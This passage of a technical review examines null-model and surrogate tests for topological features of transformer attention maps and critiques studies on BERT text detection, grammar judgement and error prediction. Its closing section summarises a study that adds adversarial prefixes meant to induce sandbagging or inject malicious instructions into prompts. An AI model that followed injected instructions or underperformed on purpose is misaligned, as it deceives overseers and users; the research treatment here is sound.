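3. Compute the barcode of the shuffled map.
4. Repeat this L times and report z = (T − m)/s, where T is the feature in the real map, and m and s are its mean and standard deviation over the surrogates.

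Each row keeps the same numbers, so the shuffle preserves token count, every row's entropy and maximum, and first-token mass. It also preserves the distance to the first-token pattern and the number of edges at any cutoff. The first column and the diagonal stay in place because graph features can depend on both. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that features based on the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from a graph's edge weights, encode how much attention the sinks receive and discount self-attention.

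Step 2 must shuffle each row separately because applying the same reordering to all rows and columns would only rename the tokens, which AlMarri notes leaves the H0 bars unchanged. A single permutation is enough when there is only one row, as in *VAttnPO* (2026), a training method for models that process images. It shuffles one probability distribution over image patches, which preserves the distribution's entropy and concentration but breaks the link between probabilities and image locations.

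Very short texts have too few possible arrangements for a test. At four tokens, only the last row has two entries to swap, so there are two possible maps, but at ten tokens there are about 5 × 10^15. With L surrogates, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(L + 1), so *Statistical Testing on Directed Graphs by Surrogate Data Generation* (2026) sets L high enough to bring this limit below the corrected significance level. Testing one feature in each of BERT-base's 144 heads at a 5% level with a Bonferroni correction requires 2,880 surrogates per text. A p-value based on ranks is safer than one based on z-scores because loop lengths are often far from normally distributed.

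### Heads in which H0 cannot change

Suppose every token after the first gives more than half its attention to one earlier token. By the row-maximum identity, the H0 bars are then 1 minus the row maxima. The shuffle keeps the value of each row maximum and can change only its column, so every surrogate has exactly the same H0 barcode as the real map. In such a head, H0 adds no information beyond the row maxima. The standard deviation s is zero, so z is undefined, and a study should report this as "no variation possible" rather than as a failed test.

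A weaker version holds for heads in which only some tokens have such a majority link. These links never form a cycle, so Kruskal's algorithm adds them all before any weaker link. If k tokens lack a majority link, the other n − 1 − k bars are therefore fixed. The k remaining bars have lengths between 0.5 and 1, so shuffling can change the H0 mean by at most 0.5k/(n − 1). With 100 tokens and k = 10, this limit is about 0.05.

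Attention to the first token can by itself fix many bars. If later tokens put an average of 80% of their attention on the first token, at least 60% of them must put more than half there, and the bars for those tokens cannot change. Barbero and colleagues found that the average exceeded 80% in nearly half the heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

If every later token gives more than half its attention to the first token, every other link is weaker than 0.5, so the missing-loop argument applies to the real map and all surrogates. H1 is then empty in every map, and the shuffle cannot reveal any topological difference. The shuffle also leaves perfectly even attention unchanged, because the entries it swaps are equal.

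### Where a difference can appear

Swapping the two middle entries in the last row of the ring map gives the filled map, which has the same H0 bars but no loop. A map can therefore differ from its surrogates in loops even when it does not differ in H0. But z is only 1 here, because there are only two equally likely arrangements.

H0 can change in more diffuse heads. In a map with the rows (1), (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), all H0 bars have length 0.6. If we swap the middle two entries of the last row, token 2 doesn't connect to the others until distance 0.9, and the mean bar length rises from 0.6 to 0.7. At an attention cutoff of 0.4, the swap also raises the number of components from 1 to 2 and the cycle rank from 0 to 1.

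This shuffle fixes the edge and token counts in the formula for cycle rank, so cycle rank and the number of components always change by the same amount and have the same z-score at every cutoff. Surplus components and surplus cycles in a causal head are therefore the same result.

A large z-score can reflect a simple statistic that the shuffle doesn't preserve, rather than interesting structure. In the 100-token head with two sinks described earlier, 98 tokens give 0.45 of their attention to each sink, and the graph has 97 loops. The shuffle keeps the share that goes to the first token but moves the other 0.45 to a random earlier token. That token usually has a strong link to the first token already, so the new triangle fills at once. The surrogates have 4.2 loops on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9, which gives the real map a z-score of about 49. The attention that the second token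 receives accounts for the whole difference, since every surrogate has 97 loops if the shuffle also leaves column 2 in place.

A careful test should therefore also keep the columns of separators and other known sinks fixed. It should account for recency too, since many heads attend more to nearby tokens and a full shuffle destroys that pattern. One option is to swap only entries at similar distances back in the text.

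BERT needs a different surrogate, which keeps the diagonal and the special-token columns and permutes everything else. H0 can change under this surrogate even if every row maximum is above 0.5. In the earlier example of four tokens in two close pairs, the H0 mean is at least 0.37. If each token's strong link goes to a random other token instead, 78 of the 81 possible combinations connect all four tokens, and the H0 mean falls to 0.1. A count of mutual links would also detect this difference.

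### From standing out to adding information

A barcode can differ from its surrogates in every text without helping to predict the label. If human-written and machine-written texts both have ten more loops than their surrogates, the attention has structure beyond the simple statistics, but that structure does not help a detector. To measure added information, researchers can train one classifier on the simple baselines and another on the baselines plus each feature's excess over its surrogate mean, then compare the two.

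Surrogates can also provide the baseline. A second classifier uses barcode features from shuffled maps instead of real ones, with everything else unchanged. Both classifiers then have the same number of inputs, and the shuffled barcodes contain any nonlinear functions of length and row maxima that the real ones contain. If the two classifiers perform equally well, the preserved statistics explain the real barcodes' performance. Averaging the features over many surrogates per text prevents the noise of a single shuffle from lowering the second classifier's performance.

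### What other controls rule out

Several other controls are easier to run, but each leaves more explanations open.

| Control | What it keeps | What a difference from the real map rules out | What could still explain the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row shuffle, causal map | Token count, row entropies and maxima, first-token mass, edge weights | Those statistics as a full explanation | Other sinks, recency, finer arrangement |
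| Random graph with the same edge weights | Token count, edge weights | The distribution of weights alone | The causal mask, row sums, first-token attention |
| Random model weights | Text, token count, architecture | The architecture alone | Any effect of training, including sinks and sharper attention |
| Shuffled words | Token count, vocabulary, trained model | Length and word choice alone | Any change in entropy or first-token mass |
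| First token removed, rows not rescaled | Shares among the other tokens | Links through the first token | First-token mass, which still scales the remaining links |
| First token removed, rows rescaled | Relative shares among the other tokens | Links through the first token and most of its effect on scale | Length, entropy, other sinks |

Random graphs are a poor control for H0 in causal maps. When every token after the first gives more than half its attention to one earlier token, those n − 1 links are the strongest edges and form a tree, so the H0 sum is as small as the weights allow. Placing the same weights on random pairs can only keep the sum the same or increase it. With 100 tokens, random placement would leave about 13 without any strong link. The real map would look highly organised by comparison, regardless of the text, because the causal mask and the row sums guarantee the tree.

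A random-weight control usually changes too much at once. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) uses a tighter control, drawing random matrices with the mean and standard deviation of the trained ones in each layer. Its method for finding heads that map words to related words identified 250 among the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL and only 5 among the random matrices. Matching the weights' mean and standard deviation does not match the entropy or first-token mass of the attention they produce, so a barcode comparison would still mix differences in these statistics with differences in arrangement.

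Shuffling the words and rerunning the model has a similar weakness. AlMarri distinguishes this from renaming the tokens of a fixed map, because a new word order can change the attention weights.

### Precedents in neuroscience and topology

Giusti, Pastalkova and colleagues (2015) ran a surrogate test of this kind on brain recordings in *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations*. They measured the correlations between 88 neurons in a rat's hippocampus and counted holes as they added pairs of neurons from most to least correlated. They then shuffled all off-diagonal entries of the correlation matrix 1,000 times. The real matrix had about a tenth as many holes as the shuffled ones (p < 0.001), so a test only for extra holes would have missed the effect.

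Giusti and colleagues also tested whether their result arose because some neurons were more correlated with the whole population. They drew random matrices whose expected row sums matched the data. These gave similar results to the plain shuffles, so row sums did not explain the result. Every row of an attention map sums to 1, so the comparable control would match column sums, the total attention each token receives.

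A difference from shuffled data may reveal little about its cause, as another experiment by Giusti and colleagues shows. The real neurons they studied each fire when the rat is in a particular place. They also simulated neurons whose preferred places they had scrambled into random pixels, which removed the spatial geometry. The correlation matrices of the scrambled neurons still had significantly fewer holes than the shuffled matrices, because these neurons all responded to the same moving animal. Only a comparison with matrices built from random points in space separated the real neurons from the scrambled ones. *Integral Betti signatures of brain, climate and financial networks* later applied the same curves to other correlation matrices.

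A universal null distribution would make surrogates unnecessary. Bobrowski and Skraba (2023), in *A universal null-distribution for topological data analysis*, conjecture that one exists for loops and higher-dimensional holes in random point clouds. For each bar they take the ratio π of death to birth and, for Vietoris–Rips complexes, compute

ℓ = log log π + B

where B shifts the values so that their average is the same for every barcode. The distribution of ℓ then looked the same for uniform points, heavy-tailed points, chaotic systems and natural images. It also fitted the sentences of a whole book after a language model had turned them into vectors. If the conjecture holds, the p-value of a bar is exp(−e^ℓ), and no simulation is needed.

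The recipe does not carry over to attention maps. It applies to points in space, while attention distances can violate the triangle inequality. In a causal map, no loop is born before 0.5 or lasts past 1, so π cannot exceed 2. The point clouds in the earlier preprint, *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (Bobrowski and Skraba, 2022), had 10,000 to a million points, and B is hard to estimate from a few loops. With a single loop, as in the ring map, the shift cancels the loop's ratio, and the p-value is 0.57 however long the loop lasts.

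H0 is also excluded, because its bars are born at zero, which makes the ratio undefined. *Cluster-Persistence for Weighted Graphs* (2023) avoids this by recording a component only once it reaches a minimum size. However, even a valid p-value would only show that a loop is surprising in a random point cloud, and the same loop may be ordinary among attention maps with the same entropy and first-token mass.

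### Null models in studies of attention

The closest use of surrogate attention maps, *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026), tests conductance rather than topological features. Conductance is low when little attention crosses between two parts of the graph. The study compares each map with random maps that preserve constraints specific to attention, and expresses the difference as a z-score. Maps from hallucinated answers deviated systematically from their own random versions, so map size alone could not explain the signal. Controlling for length reduced some AUROC values by up to 0.28, leaving those for conductance-type features between 0.62 and 0.84. The direction of the effect reversed between two data sets, so a detector needs labelled examples to establish whether a high or low score indicates hallucination.

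Other studies leave the attention maps unchanged and randomise something else. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment*, compare 62,480 graphs of attention heads with human brain networks. The similarities exceeded those for three kinds of random graph, but these were made by randomising the brain networks, so the test cannot show whether simple attention statistics produce the similarity. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* shuffles which value vector belongs to which token. This is a sensible test of how a sink affects a head's output, but it would leave every barcode unchanged.

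*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows how much the choice of null model matters. It examines loops among a model's internal vectors for genes, not among tokens in an attention map. In lung data, the loops were significantly more persistent than those in shuffled vectors in 11 of 12 layers. When the comparison was instead with nearest-neighbour graphs rewired to preserve each gene's number of links, none of 24 tests was significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on which genes are neighbours. But rewiring changes which genes are neighbours, so the result fits better with the view that graphs with the same link counts produce similar loops by chance.

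*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) includes a control that could serve as a template for handling the recency problem. It sorts gene pairs into bins by how strongly the genes are expressed together, which is the main confounder, and permutes labels only within each bin. The study also uses a null model that preserves link counts, with 200 permutations. Neither control involves computing barcodes of shuffled attention maps.

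### Removing the first token

Many studies remove the sink instead of preserving it. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) sets the first token's column to zero and calls this common practice. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) resets the weights of the first few tokens of a response to the average and rescales the rest.

These choices affect the barcode differently. One example is a map with the rows (1), (0.6, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.6, 0.28, 0.02, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.02, 0.18, 0.18, 0.02). Every later token gives 0.6 of its attention to the first, so H1 is empty. Deleting the first token exposes a ring in H1 through tokens 2, 3, 5 and 4.

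| Treatment of the first token | Loop born | Loop dies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | – | – | no loop |
| Deleted, rows not rescaled | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Deleted, rows rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

If every later token gives the same share s of its attention to the first token, rescaling the rows after deleting that token multiplies all loop lengths by 1/(1 − s), here 2.5. Without rescaling, loop lengths still depend on how much attention the deleted token received. But if a row gave 0.99 of its attention to that token, rescaling magnifies the small differences among the remaining weights a hundredfold. Setting the token's column to zero but keeping the token in the graph has the same effect on loops as deleting it without rescaling, and adds an H0 bar of length 1. Masking the token before the softmax rescales the rows automatically, but masking it in every layer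 also changes the vectors from which later layers compute their attention.

The December 2025 blog post *Attention Sinks Play Topologically Important Roles in Current LLM Architecture* reports that masking the first token, the attention sink, destroyed loops in the earlier layers and created them in the deeper layers. The author calls the sink a "bridge" in the earlier layers and a "cone" that suppresses loops in the deeper ones. A model with random weights showed only noise, which the author takes as proof that training produced both roles. The post does not specify whether masking also rescaled the rows, and the author doubts that the result holds beyond one model and prompt.

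Both effects can have simple geometric causes. By the missing-loop argument, a star-shaped head has no loops, so removing the first token can only leave the number of loops at zero or raise it, as in the five-token map. In the ring map, the only loop runs through the first token, so removing that token removes the loop. The sign of the change therefore depends largely on whether the head is star-shaped, which may already be clear from first-token shares.

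The random-weight control cannot show whether a difference in loops comes from a learned attention sink or from a learned role for the loops themselves. *What are you sinking?* reports that sinks emerge early in training and that trained models such as LLaMA have star-like attention graphs with few loops. A model with random weights has no comparable star, so it would not show this pattern even if the loops in the trained model had no learned role.

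The post also examines one deep head on a sentence about a quick brown fox, repeated twice. After masking, "quick" in the second copy attends strongly to "brown" in the first, a copying pattern known as induction. The author infers that the sink suppresses this copying. But if each token has only one link to an earlier token, the links cannot form a loop, so the loops must include weaker links than those that show the copying.

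Shuffling the rows before removing the first token would be a fairer comparison. In the five-token map, the shuffle has six equally likely outcomes, and two of them gain a loop of the same length when the first token is removed. Because a third of the surrogates also gain this loop, its appearance is weak evidence that the model learned to suppress it.

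## Tests on BERT-type models: text detection, grammar and altered inputs

Most early studies of attention topology used BERT or a closely related model. They compared their features with word frequencies or other neural classifiers, not with token count, attention entropy or row maxima. Their published results still limit how much of the features' performance sequence length could explain, and some show which features contribute most. Calculations without a named source were made for this report.

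### Detecting machine-written text

Kushnareva and colleagues trained logistic regressions on features of BERT's attention maps to separate human-written from machine-written texts in three data sets. WebText pairs human texts from Reddit with output from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The Amazon set pairs product reviews with imitations by the larger GPT-2 XL, and RealNews pairs news articles with articles by the generator GROVER. Each set has equal numbers of human and machine texts, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. These generators are far weaker than current models, so the accuracies are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between groups of features is still useful.

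| Inputs to the classifier | WebText, accuracy (%) | Amazon (%) | RealNews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of words and word pairs | 68.1 | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 88.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| Graph counts at fixed cutoffs | 86.9 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| Barcode features | 84.2 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
| Distances to attention patterns | 85.4 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| All three groups of attention features | 87.7 | 61.1 | 63.6 |

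The pattern distances depend only on where attention goes and how concentrated it is, so they involve no homology. Yet they beat the barcodes on all three data sets. Adding the barcodes and graph counts to the pattern distances raises accuracy by 2.3 points on WebText, 0.1 on Amazon and 1.3 on RealNews.

The gain on WebText is about 115 of 5,000 test texts, which is too many to be chance even if the two classifiers never made the same mistake. On Amazon the gain is about 8 of 8,000 texts. On RealNews it is about 104 of 8,000, which is significant if the two classifiers disagree on fewer than 35% of the texts. The disagreement is probably below that level, because one classifier has all the inputs of the other.

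Barcodes account for a smaller share of these gains. The full feature set beats the better of the other two groups by only 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6 points, so if extra inputs never lower accuracy, barcodes add at most that much to those two groups combined. This is partly because the graph counts already include the number of components at several cutoffs, which is a coarse version of the H0 barcode.

H1 features seem to matter least. Kushnareva and colleagues report that leaving out the H1 features and the number of directed cycles saves a lot of computation and reduces accuracy only slightly. Since H1 is the only part of the barcode that simple counting cannot replace, this result is evidence against a large contribution from topology in the strict sense, at least for this task.

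### What the 128-token cap leaves in place

Kushnareva and colleagues truncate texts to at most 128 tokens, but texts below this cap still differ in length. A 60-token review has 59 finite H0 bars, compared with 127 for a text that fills the cap. If the average bar length is 0.5 in both cases, the H0 sums are 29.5 and 63.5.

They report the mean and standard deviation of the original lengths, so we can estimate how many texts fall short. For the last two columns, we assume that lengths follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long right tail and no negative values.

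| Data set | Human length | Machine length | Human texts below the cap | Machine texts below the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | 593 ± 177 | 515 ± 322 | under 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Amazon | 179 ± 170 | 177 ± 171 | 49% | 50% |
| RealNews | 721 ± 636 | 519 ± 203 | 2.9% | under 0.1% |

About half of the Amazon reviews are below the token cap, so their lengths vary widely. But the two classes have almost the same length distribution, so this variation adds noise to the features without helping to predict the label. In WebText, short texts are mostly machine-written, while in RealNews they are mostly human-written. A detector that learned to use length on one of these data sets would therefore make mistakes on the other.

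The estimate for WebText depends on the assumed distribution. A normal distribution would put 11% of the machine-written texts below the cap. But Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and standard deviation, allows up to 41% of machine-written texts and 13% of human-written ones to fall below it. A classifier that uses only the truncated token count cannot distinguish texts that fill the cap, so its accuracy is at most about 70%. This limit holds whether the reported lengths are in words or tokens.

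On the same data set, the H0 sum alone reaches an accuracy of 82%. Token count therefore cannot explain this result. Length differences would also make the sums lower for machine-written texts, because short texts have low H0 sums and are mostly machine-written, whereas Kushnareva and colleagues found lower sums for human-written texts.

Concentrated attention is a better candidate, because in many heads the lengths of the H0 bars are 1 minus the row maxima. Training a classifier on the average row maximum of each head would test whether the spanning tree adds anything more, but Kushnareva and colleagues did not do this.

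They tested whether the features encode sentence length, using a task with six length classes. Length could be predicted from the topological features of a single head in layer 1 and in some heads of layers 2, 4, 5 and 9 to 11. For an input of n tokens, every head has exactly n − 1 finite H0 bars, so the token count is available from all 144 heads. The differences between heads must therefore come from how easily a logistic regression can extract the count, not from where BERT stores sentence length.

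### Judging grammar on CoLA

Cherniavskii and colleagues used the same kinds of features to predict whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Their English data set, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), contains sentences from linguistics publications with the original authors' judgements. About 70% of the sentences are acceptable, so a classifier that accepts every sentence is about 70% accurate. The Matthews correlation is more informative, because it is 0 for such a classifier and 1 for a perfect one.

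The next table gives Matthews correlations. Frozen BERT has only its general training, while fine-tuned BERT was also trained on CoLA. Out-of-domain sentences come from publications not used in the training data.

| Inputs to the classifier | Frozen, in-domain | Frozen, out-of-domain | Fine-tuned, in-domain | Fine-tuned, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's own sentence vector | 0.037 | 0.082 | 0.580 | 0.536 |
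| H0 mean of each head | 0.338 | 0.372 | 0.635 | 0.542 |
| All attention features | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.725 | 0.565 |

The large improvement for frozen BERT is over a baseline that hardly beats chance. It shows that a linear classifier can get information about grammar from attention maps that it cannot get from BERT's sentence vector, but it does not show that this information is topological. The classifiers labelled "BERT + TDA" in the paper receive only the attention features, without the sentence vector, so the comparison is not nested, although the label suggests it is.

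The gains from the H0 mean do not carry over well to other languages. On the Italian test set, the H0 mean lowers the correlation from 0.140 to 0.055 for a frozen Italian BERT and from 0.382 to 0.370 for a fine-tuned one. On Swedish test sentences, it lowers the correlation for a fine-tuned model from 0.500 to 0.375. The full set of features gives a higher correlation than the H0 mean in all three cases.

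In English, the leading principal component of fine-tuned BERT's features reached an in-domain correlation of 0.609 alone, compared with 0.632 for all 100 components. This principal component mainly reflects edges and connected components in the last layer. At a fixed cutoff, the number of edges is the number of token pairs whose attention exceeds that cutoff, so one measure of how concentrated attention is in the last layer could account for most of the in-domain result. Out of domain, the leading principal component alone reached 0.482, compared with 0.558 for all 100.

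Cherniavskii and colleagues conclude that token count influences the classifier for most kinds of sentence, and that attention to the first token contributes little. By "first token" they presumably mean the first word, because they list attention to [CLS], the special token at the start of BERT's input, separately. The second finding therefore does not rule out an attention sink at [CLS]. A component that combines nearly all the attention patterns in the lower and middle layers ranks third in influence. A component for attention to [CLS] and to the next token ranks fifth, just ahead of token count.

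AlMarri comes closest to a fair test on CoLA, using a fine-tuned BERT and fitting the same kind of logistic regression to three sets of inputs. The attention statistics include the entropy and row maximum of each head.

| Inputs | Number of inputs | Matthews correlation, in-domain | Matthews correlation, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H0 features | 1,440 | 0.585 | 0.438 |
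| Attention statistics | 576 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| Fine-tuned BERT itself | – | 0.599 | 0.545 |

The simple attention statistics score higher than the H0 features on both test sets, with fewer than half as many inputs. The out-of-domain difference is 0.070, and its 95% interval just includes zero. AlMarri notes that the same penalty on large weights may not suit two feature sets of different sizes, so the H0 features could do better with other settings. The comparison also leaves out H1 features.

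The classifier based on token count labelled every sentence acceptable, which gives a Matthews correlation of 0 even if length does predict acceptability. Suppose there were equal numbers of short and long sentences, and 80% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones were acceptable. The best guess for every sentence would be "acceptable", so the correlation would be 0, but length would still have an AUROC of 0.62. AlMarri's result therefore shows that length alone cannot produce the H0 score, but not that length contributes nothing to it.

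AlMarri did not combine the two sets, so it is still unknown whether the H0 features add information. The surviving records contain neither the features nor the individual predictions, so a combined classifier would require recomputing everything.

Small differences on CoLA should also be interpreted cautiously because the out-of-domain sentences come from only six sources. Resampling sentences gives AlMarri a 95% interval for BERT of 0.464 to 0.623, but resampling whole sources widens it to 0.290 to 0.673. Cherniavskii and colleagues report a gain from 0.536 to 0.565 for fine-tuned BERT, which is small compared with these intervals, although an interval for the paired difference might be narrower.

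### Minimal pairs

BLiMP, a benchmark for English grammar, controls for length much better. It has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 types, and the two sentences in a pair differ only in one grammatical point, as in "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" From each pair, Cherniavskii and colleagues chose the sentence with the lower H0 mean in a single head of frozen BERT as the grammatical one.

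If both sentences in a pair have the same number of tokens, they have the same number of H0 bars, and a score based only on token count can't distinguish them. The sentence with more attention on its spanning tree then has the lower H0 mean. Vocabulary and topic are also nearly constant within a pair, unlike in CoLA or the text-detection data.

The control is weaker when BERT splits an uncommon word into several pieces, because replacing one word can then change the token count. Evenly spread attention gives an H0 mean of 0.889 for 9 tokens and 0.900 for 10, so the rule would always pick the shorter sentence. If ungrammatical sentences contained more words that BERT splits, the rule would often be right because of token count rather than grammar.

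Length cannot explain the overall results, however. Cherniavskii and colleagues report that most pairs have equal token counts. A classifier that used only length would therefore score below 75%, even if it got every unequal pair right and guessed on the rest. The best single BERT head reaches 75.4%, and combinations of heads do considerably better. Length could still matter for individual grammatical phenomena with many unequal pairs.

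| Heads that vote | BERT, H0 mean (%) | BERT, RTD (%) | RoBERTa, H0 mean (%) | RoBERTa, RTD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 75.4 | 75.4 | 81.9 | 80.8 |
| Best head for each phenomenon | 81.7 | 81.8 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| Selected ensemble | 84.3 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 88.9 |
| All 144 heads | 64.8 | 65.3 | 74.3 | 74.3 |

RoBERTa is a later model of the same type as BERT. People score 88.6%. For every row except the last, which uses no labels, Cherniavskii and colleagues generated up to 100 labelled pairs of each type and searched for the heads whose scores best identified the acceptable sentence in each pair. In the same search, they chose between two scoring rules for each head, presumably whether a lower or a higher value marks the acceptable sentence.

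None of these labelled pairs occur in BLiMP, so a head that did well on them by luck would score about 50% in the test. But the pairs came from BLiMP's generator, so the selected heads may work better on its sentence templates than on grammar in general. The published figures are the best of five runs. Without selection, BERT's heads perform at chance on three of the twelve phenomena.

A fair comparison would give simpler methods the same labels. Choosing the sentence to which BERT assigns the higher probability is correct in 84.2% of pairs without using any labels, almost exactly the accuracy of the selected H0 ensemble. An even more direct test would be to choose the sentence with the higher average row maximum, which requires the same attention maps but no spanning tree. Cherniavskii and colleagues do not report this test.

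### Do loops change the decision?

The columns labelled RTD use Representation Topology Divergence, which directly compares the attention graphs of the two sentences in a pair. A bar begins when an edge in the second graph joins two groups of tokens that are still separate in the graph of edges common to both, and it ends when the common edges also join them. The method computes RTD in both orders and labels as acceptable the sentence that gives the lower value when its graph comes first.

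This sounds like a different measurement, but it is closely related to the H0 sum. Let S_a and S_b be the H0 sums of the two graphs, and S_ab the H0 sum of the graph of common edges, in which each edge has the larger of its two distances. The construction that Cherniavskii and colleagues describe in their appendix then gives

RTD(a, b) = S_ab − S_b + L_b

where L_b is zero or positive and comes only from loops in graph b. To see why, note that the construction effectively shrinks everything the common edges connect to a single point. What remains are the gaps that only graph b closes, whose total length is S_ab − S_b, and the loops of b that the common edges do not account for.

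S_ab is the same in both directions, so it cancels in the comparison. Sentence a wins if

S_a − S_b < L_a − L_b

If neither graph has loops, the right side is zero and RTD selects the sentence with the smaller H0 sum. With equal token counts, this is also the sentence with the lower H0 mean. RTD can therefore improve on the H0 rule only through loops.

In BERT they make almost no difference. The best single head is the same for both methods, and its accuracies differ by at most 0.2 points on each of the twelve phenomena. In RoBERTa's best head, the differences reach 2.7 points, and RTD has the lower accuracy overall. The ensembles score 1.1 to 1.5 points higher with RTD, but this gain may come from the selection of heads, which differed between the two searches.

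RTD also needs both sentences to have the same number of tokens, so Cherniavskii and colleagues truncate the longer one. They acknowledge that this may remove the words that distinguish the sentences. Truncation could also add a cue, because BERT may treat a sentence without its ending as ungrammatical. This would make the task easier if the ungrammatical sentence is usually the longer one.

### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

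Kostenok and colleagues estimate how likely a BERT classifier is to be wrong, using a small neural network that turns attention features into a confidence score. They evaluate the score by discarding the least confident predictions step by step and recording how much accuracy improves on the rest. A larger area under the resulting curve means a better estimate.

Their inputs include the token count, but no baseline uses the count alone. Such a baseline matters because BERT may well make more mistakes on longer or more complex sentences. Leaving out the count would not remove the length information, because a neural network can recover it from the H0 sum and mean.

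| Method | English CoLA | Italian CoLA | Russian CoLA | WebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's output probability | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.073 | 0.122 |
| Mahalanobis distance of BERT's vectors | 0.083 | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.135 |
| Features of single attention maps | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.132 |
| The same, with features of pairs of maps | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.139 |
| Perfect ranking | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.118 | 0.156 |

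The Mahalanobis distance, an existing method, measures how far a text's vector lies from those of the training texts. Topological features of single attention maps do about as well, beating the distance by at most 0.004 and doing worse on WebText. Cross-barcodes, which compare the attention maps of two heads on the same text, clearly improve on the distance.

Much of that improvement may come from how the pairs of heads were selected. For English, Kostenok and colleagues list the score after adding the cross-barcode of each of 36 pairs. The 36 scores average 0.087, the same as the score without any cross-barcode, and only nine are higher. They then keep up to five of the most informative pairs. The English test set has 527 sentences, of which BERT misjudges about 79, so some pairs would look useful by chance. The paper lists only training and test sets, with no separate set for choosing pairs.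 The gains appear in all four data sets, which is some evidence that they are real, but finding the same gains with pairs fixed in advance would be much stronger evidence.

One advantage of cross-barcodes as a test of topology is that both maps in a pair come from the same text and so have the same token count. But the two heads can also differ in entropy or separator mass, so cross-barcodes would have to outperform a baseline that uses simple differences in those quantities.

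### Vulnerable code and unfamiliar text

Snopov and Golubinsky used barcode features to detect security flaws in source code and compared them only with CodeBERTa, a BERT-type model for code, before and after fine-tuning. Matching such a model shows that the features are competitive, but not what they measure. The code samples were all under 150 tokens but still varied in length, and one of the features, the number of H0 bars, gives a classifier the exact token count. If vulnerable functions are longer on average, token count alone might explain part of the result.

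Length is an even more serious problem in a study of unfamiliar text. In *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*, Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023) tried to recognise inputs unlike those a classifier was built for. The familiar texts were headlines and summaries of political and entertainment news. They counted an input as unfamiliar if its features lay far from those of the familiar texts.

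Distances between topological features detected film reviews as unfamiliar texts with an AUROC of 0.940, compared with 0.680 for distances between BERT's [CLS] vectors. The topological method did poorly at recognising texts from other news sources, or business news from the same source, as unfamiliar. Pollano and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to large changes of domain. But a detector based only on token count could show the same pattern, because film reviews are usually much longer than a headline and a summary, while news summaries are similar in length.

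Their own example shows how closely one feature follows length. They report an H0 persistence entropy of 3.108 for an eight-word headline. With one token per word and the two special tokens, the attention map has ten tokens and nine finite H0 bars, so the entropy can be at most log₂ 9, or 3.170 bits. (The software must be using bits, because the maximum in nats would be 2.197.) The reported value is 98% of this maximum, which depends only on token count. If other texts are similarly close to their limits, the feature is little more than the logarithm of the text's length. The limit is 5.3 bits at 40 tokens and 8.0 bits at 250.

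### Replacing words

Altering a text allows a direct comparison between its two versions, but only if the token count stays about the same. Perez and Reinauer studied 89 cases in which a small change to a sentence made BERT misclassify its sentiment as positive or negative. Only half of these changes also caused errors in a topological classifier, although it used attention graphs from the same BERT model.

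Perez and Reinauer take this as a sign of stability, but their choice of examples favours the topological classifier. They kept only the 89 changes that succeeded against BERT's output. A second classifier with different inputs would probably resist some of these changes whether or not it used topology. Testing the same 89 sentences on a classifier based on attention entropy and row maxima would show whether topology made the difference. Perez and Reinauer also note that the changes can alter sentence length, and therefore the size of the attention map.

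In *Using Topological Data Analysis to Characterize the Layers of Language Models*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of BERT with the program TextFooler, which replaced words in film reviews with synonyms. They compared the barcodes before and after the attack using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the bars of one barcode must move in total to match those of the other. The late layers changed most.

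Replacing a word with a synonym can slightly change the token count, because BERT may split an unusual synonym into several pieces. The Wasserstein distance is sensitive to this because an H0 bar with no counterpart in the other barcode typically adds half its length to the distance. A synonym that adds two tokens, each with a bar of length 0.9, therefore adds about 0.9 even if all other attention stays the same. In a long review, a shift of 0.005 in each of 180 bars would add the same amount.

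Tang and colleagues do not mention matched token counts in their abstract, but they include a simple baseline, the sum of absolute differences between a head's two attention maps. This baseline requires both maps to have the same size, so they would have to match, crop or pad maps of different sizes.

They report that the topological distances separate the layers more distinctly than this baseline does. This result compares layers and doesn't test whether the distances can predict that a text has been attacked. Measuring added information would also require a set of harmless synonym replacements and a classifier to distinguish them from attacks, tested with and without the topological distances.

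### Adding a prefix

Inserting text into a prompt changes its token count. In *The Shape of Vulnerability*, Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) put an adversarial prefix in front of ordinary prompts. One kind of prefix tries to make a model perform badly on purpose (sandbagging), and the other injects malicious instructions or code. The researchers compared the loops in the resulting attention graphs with those for the same kinds of prompt without a prefix.

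They do not describe matching inputs for length or using a length baseline. Their sample sandbagging prefix adds ten words to a 16-word text, making the input more than 60% longer. Clean prompts have no prefix in the procedure they describe, although one example of a safe coding prompt starts with a short harmless instruction.

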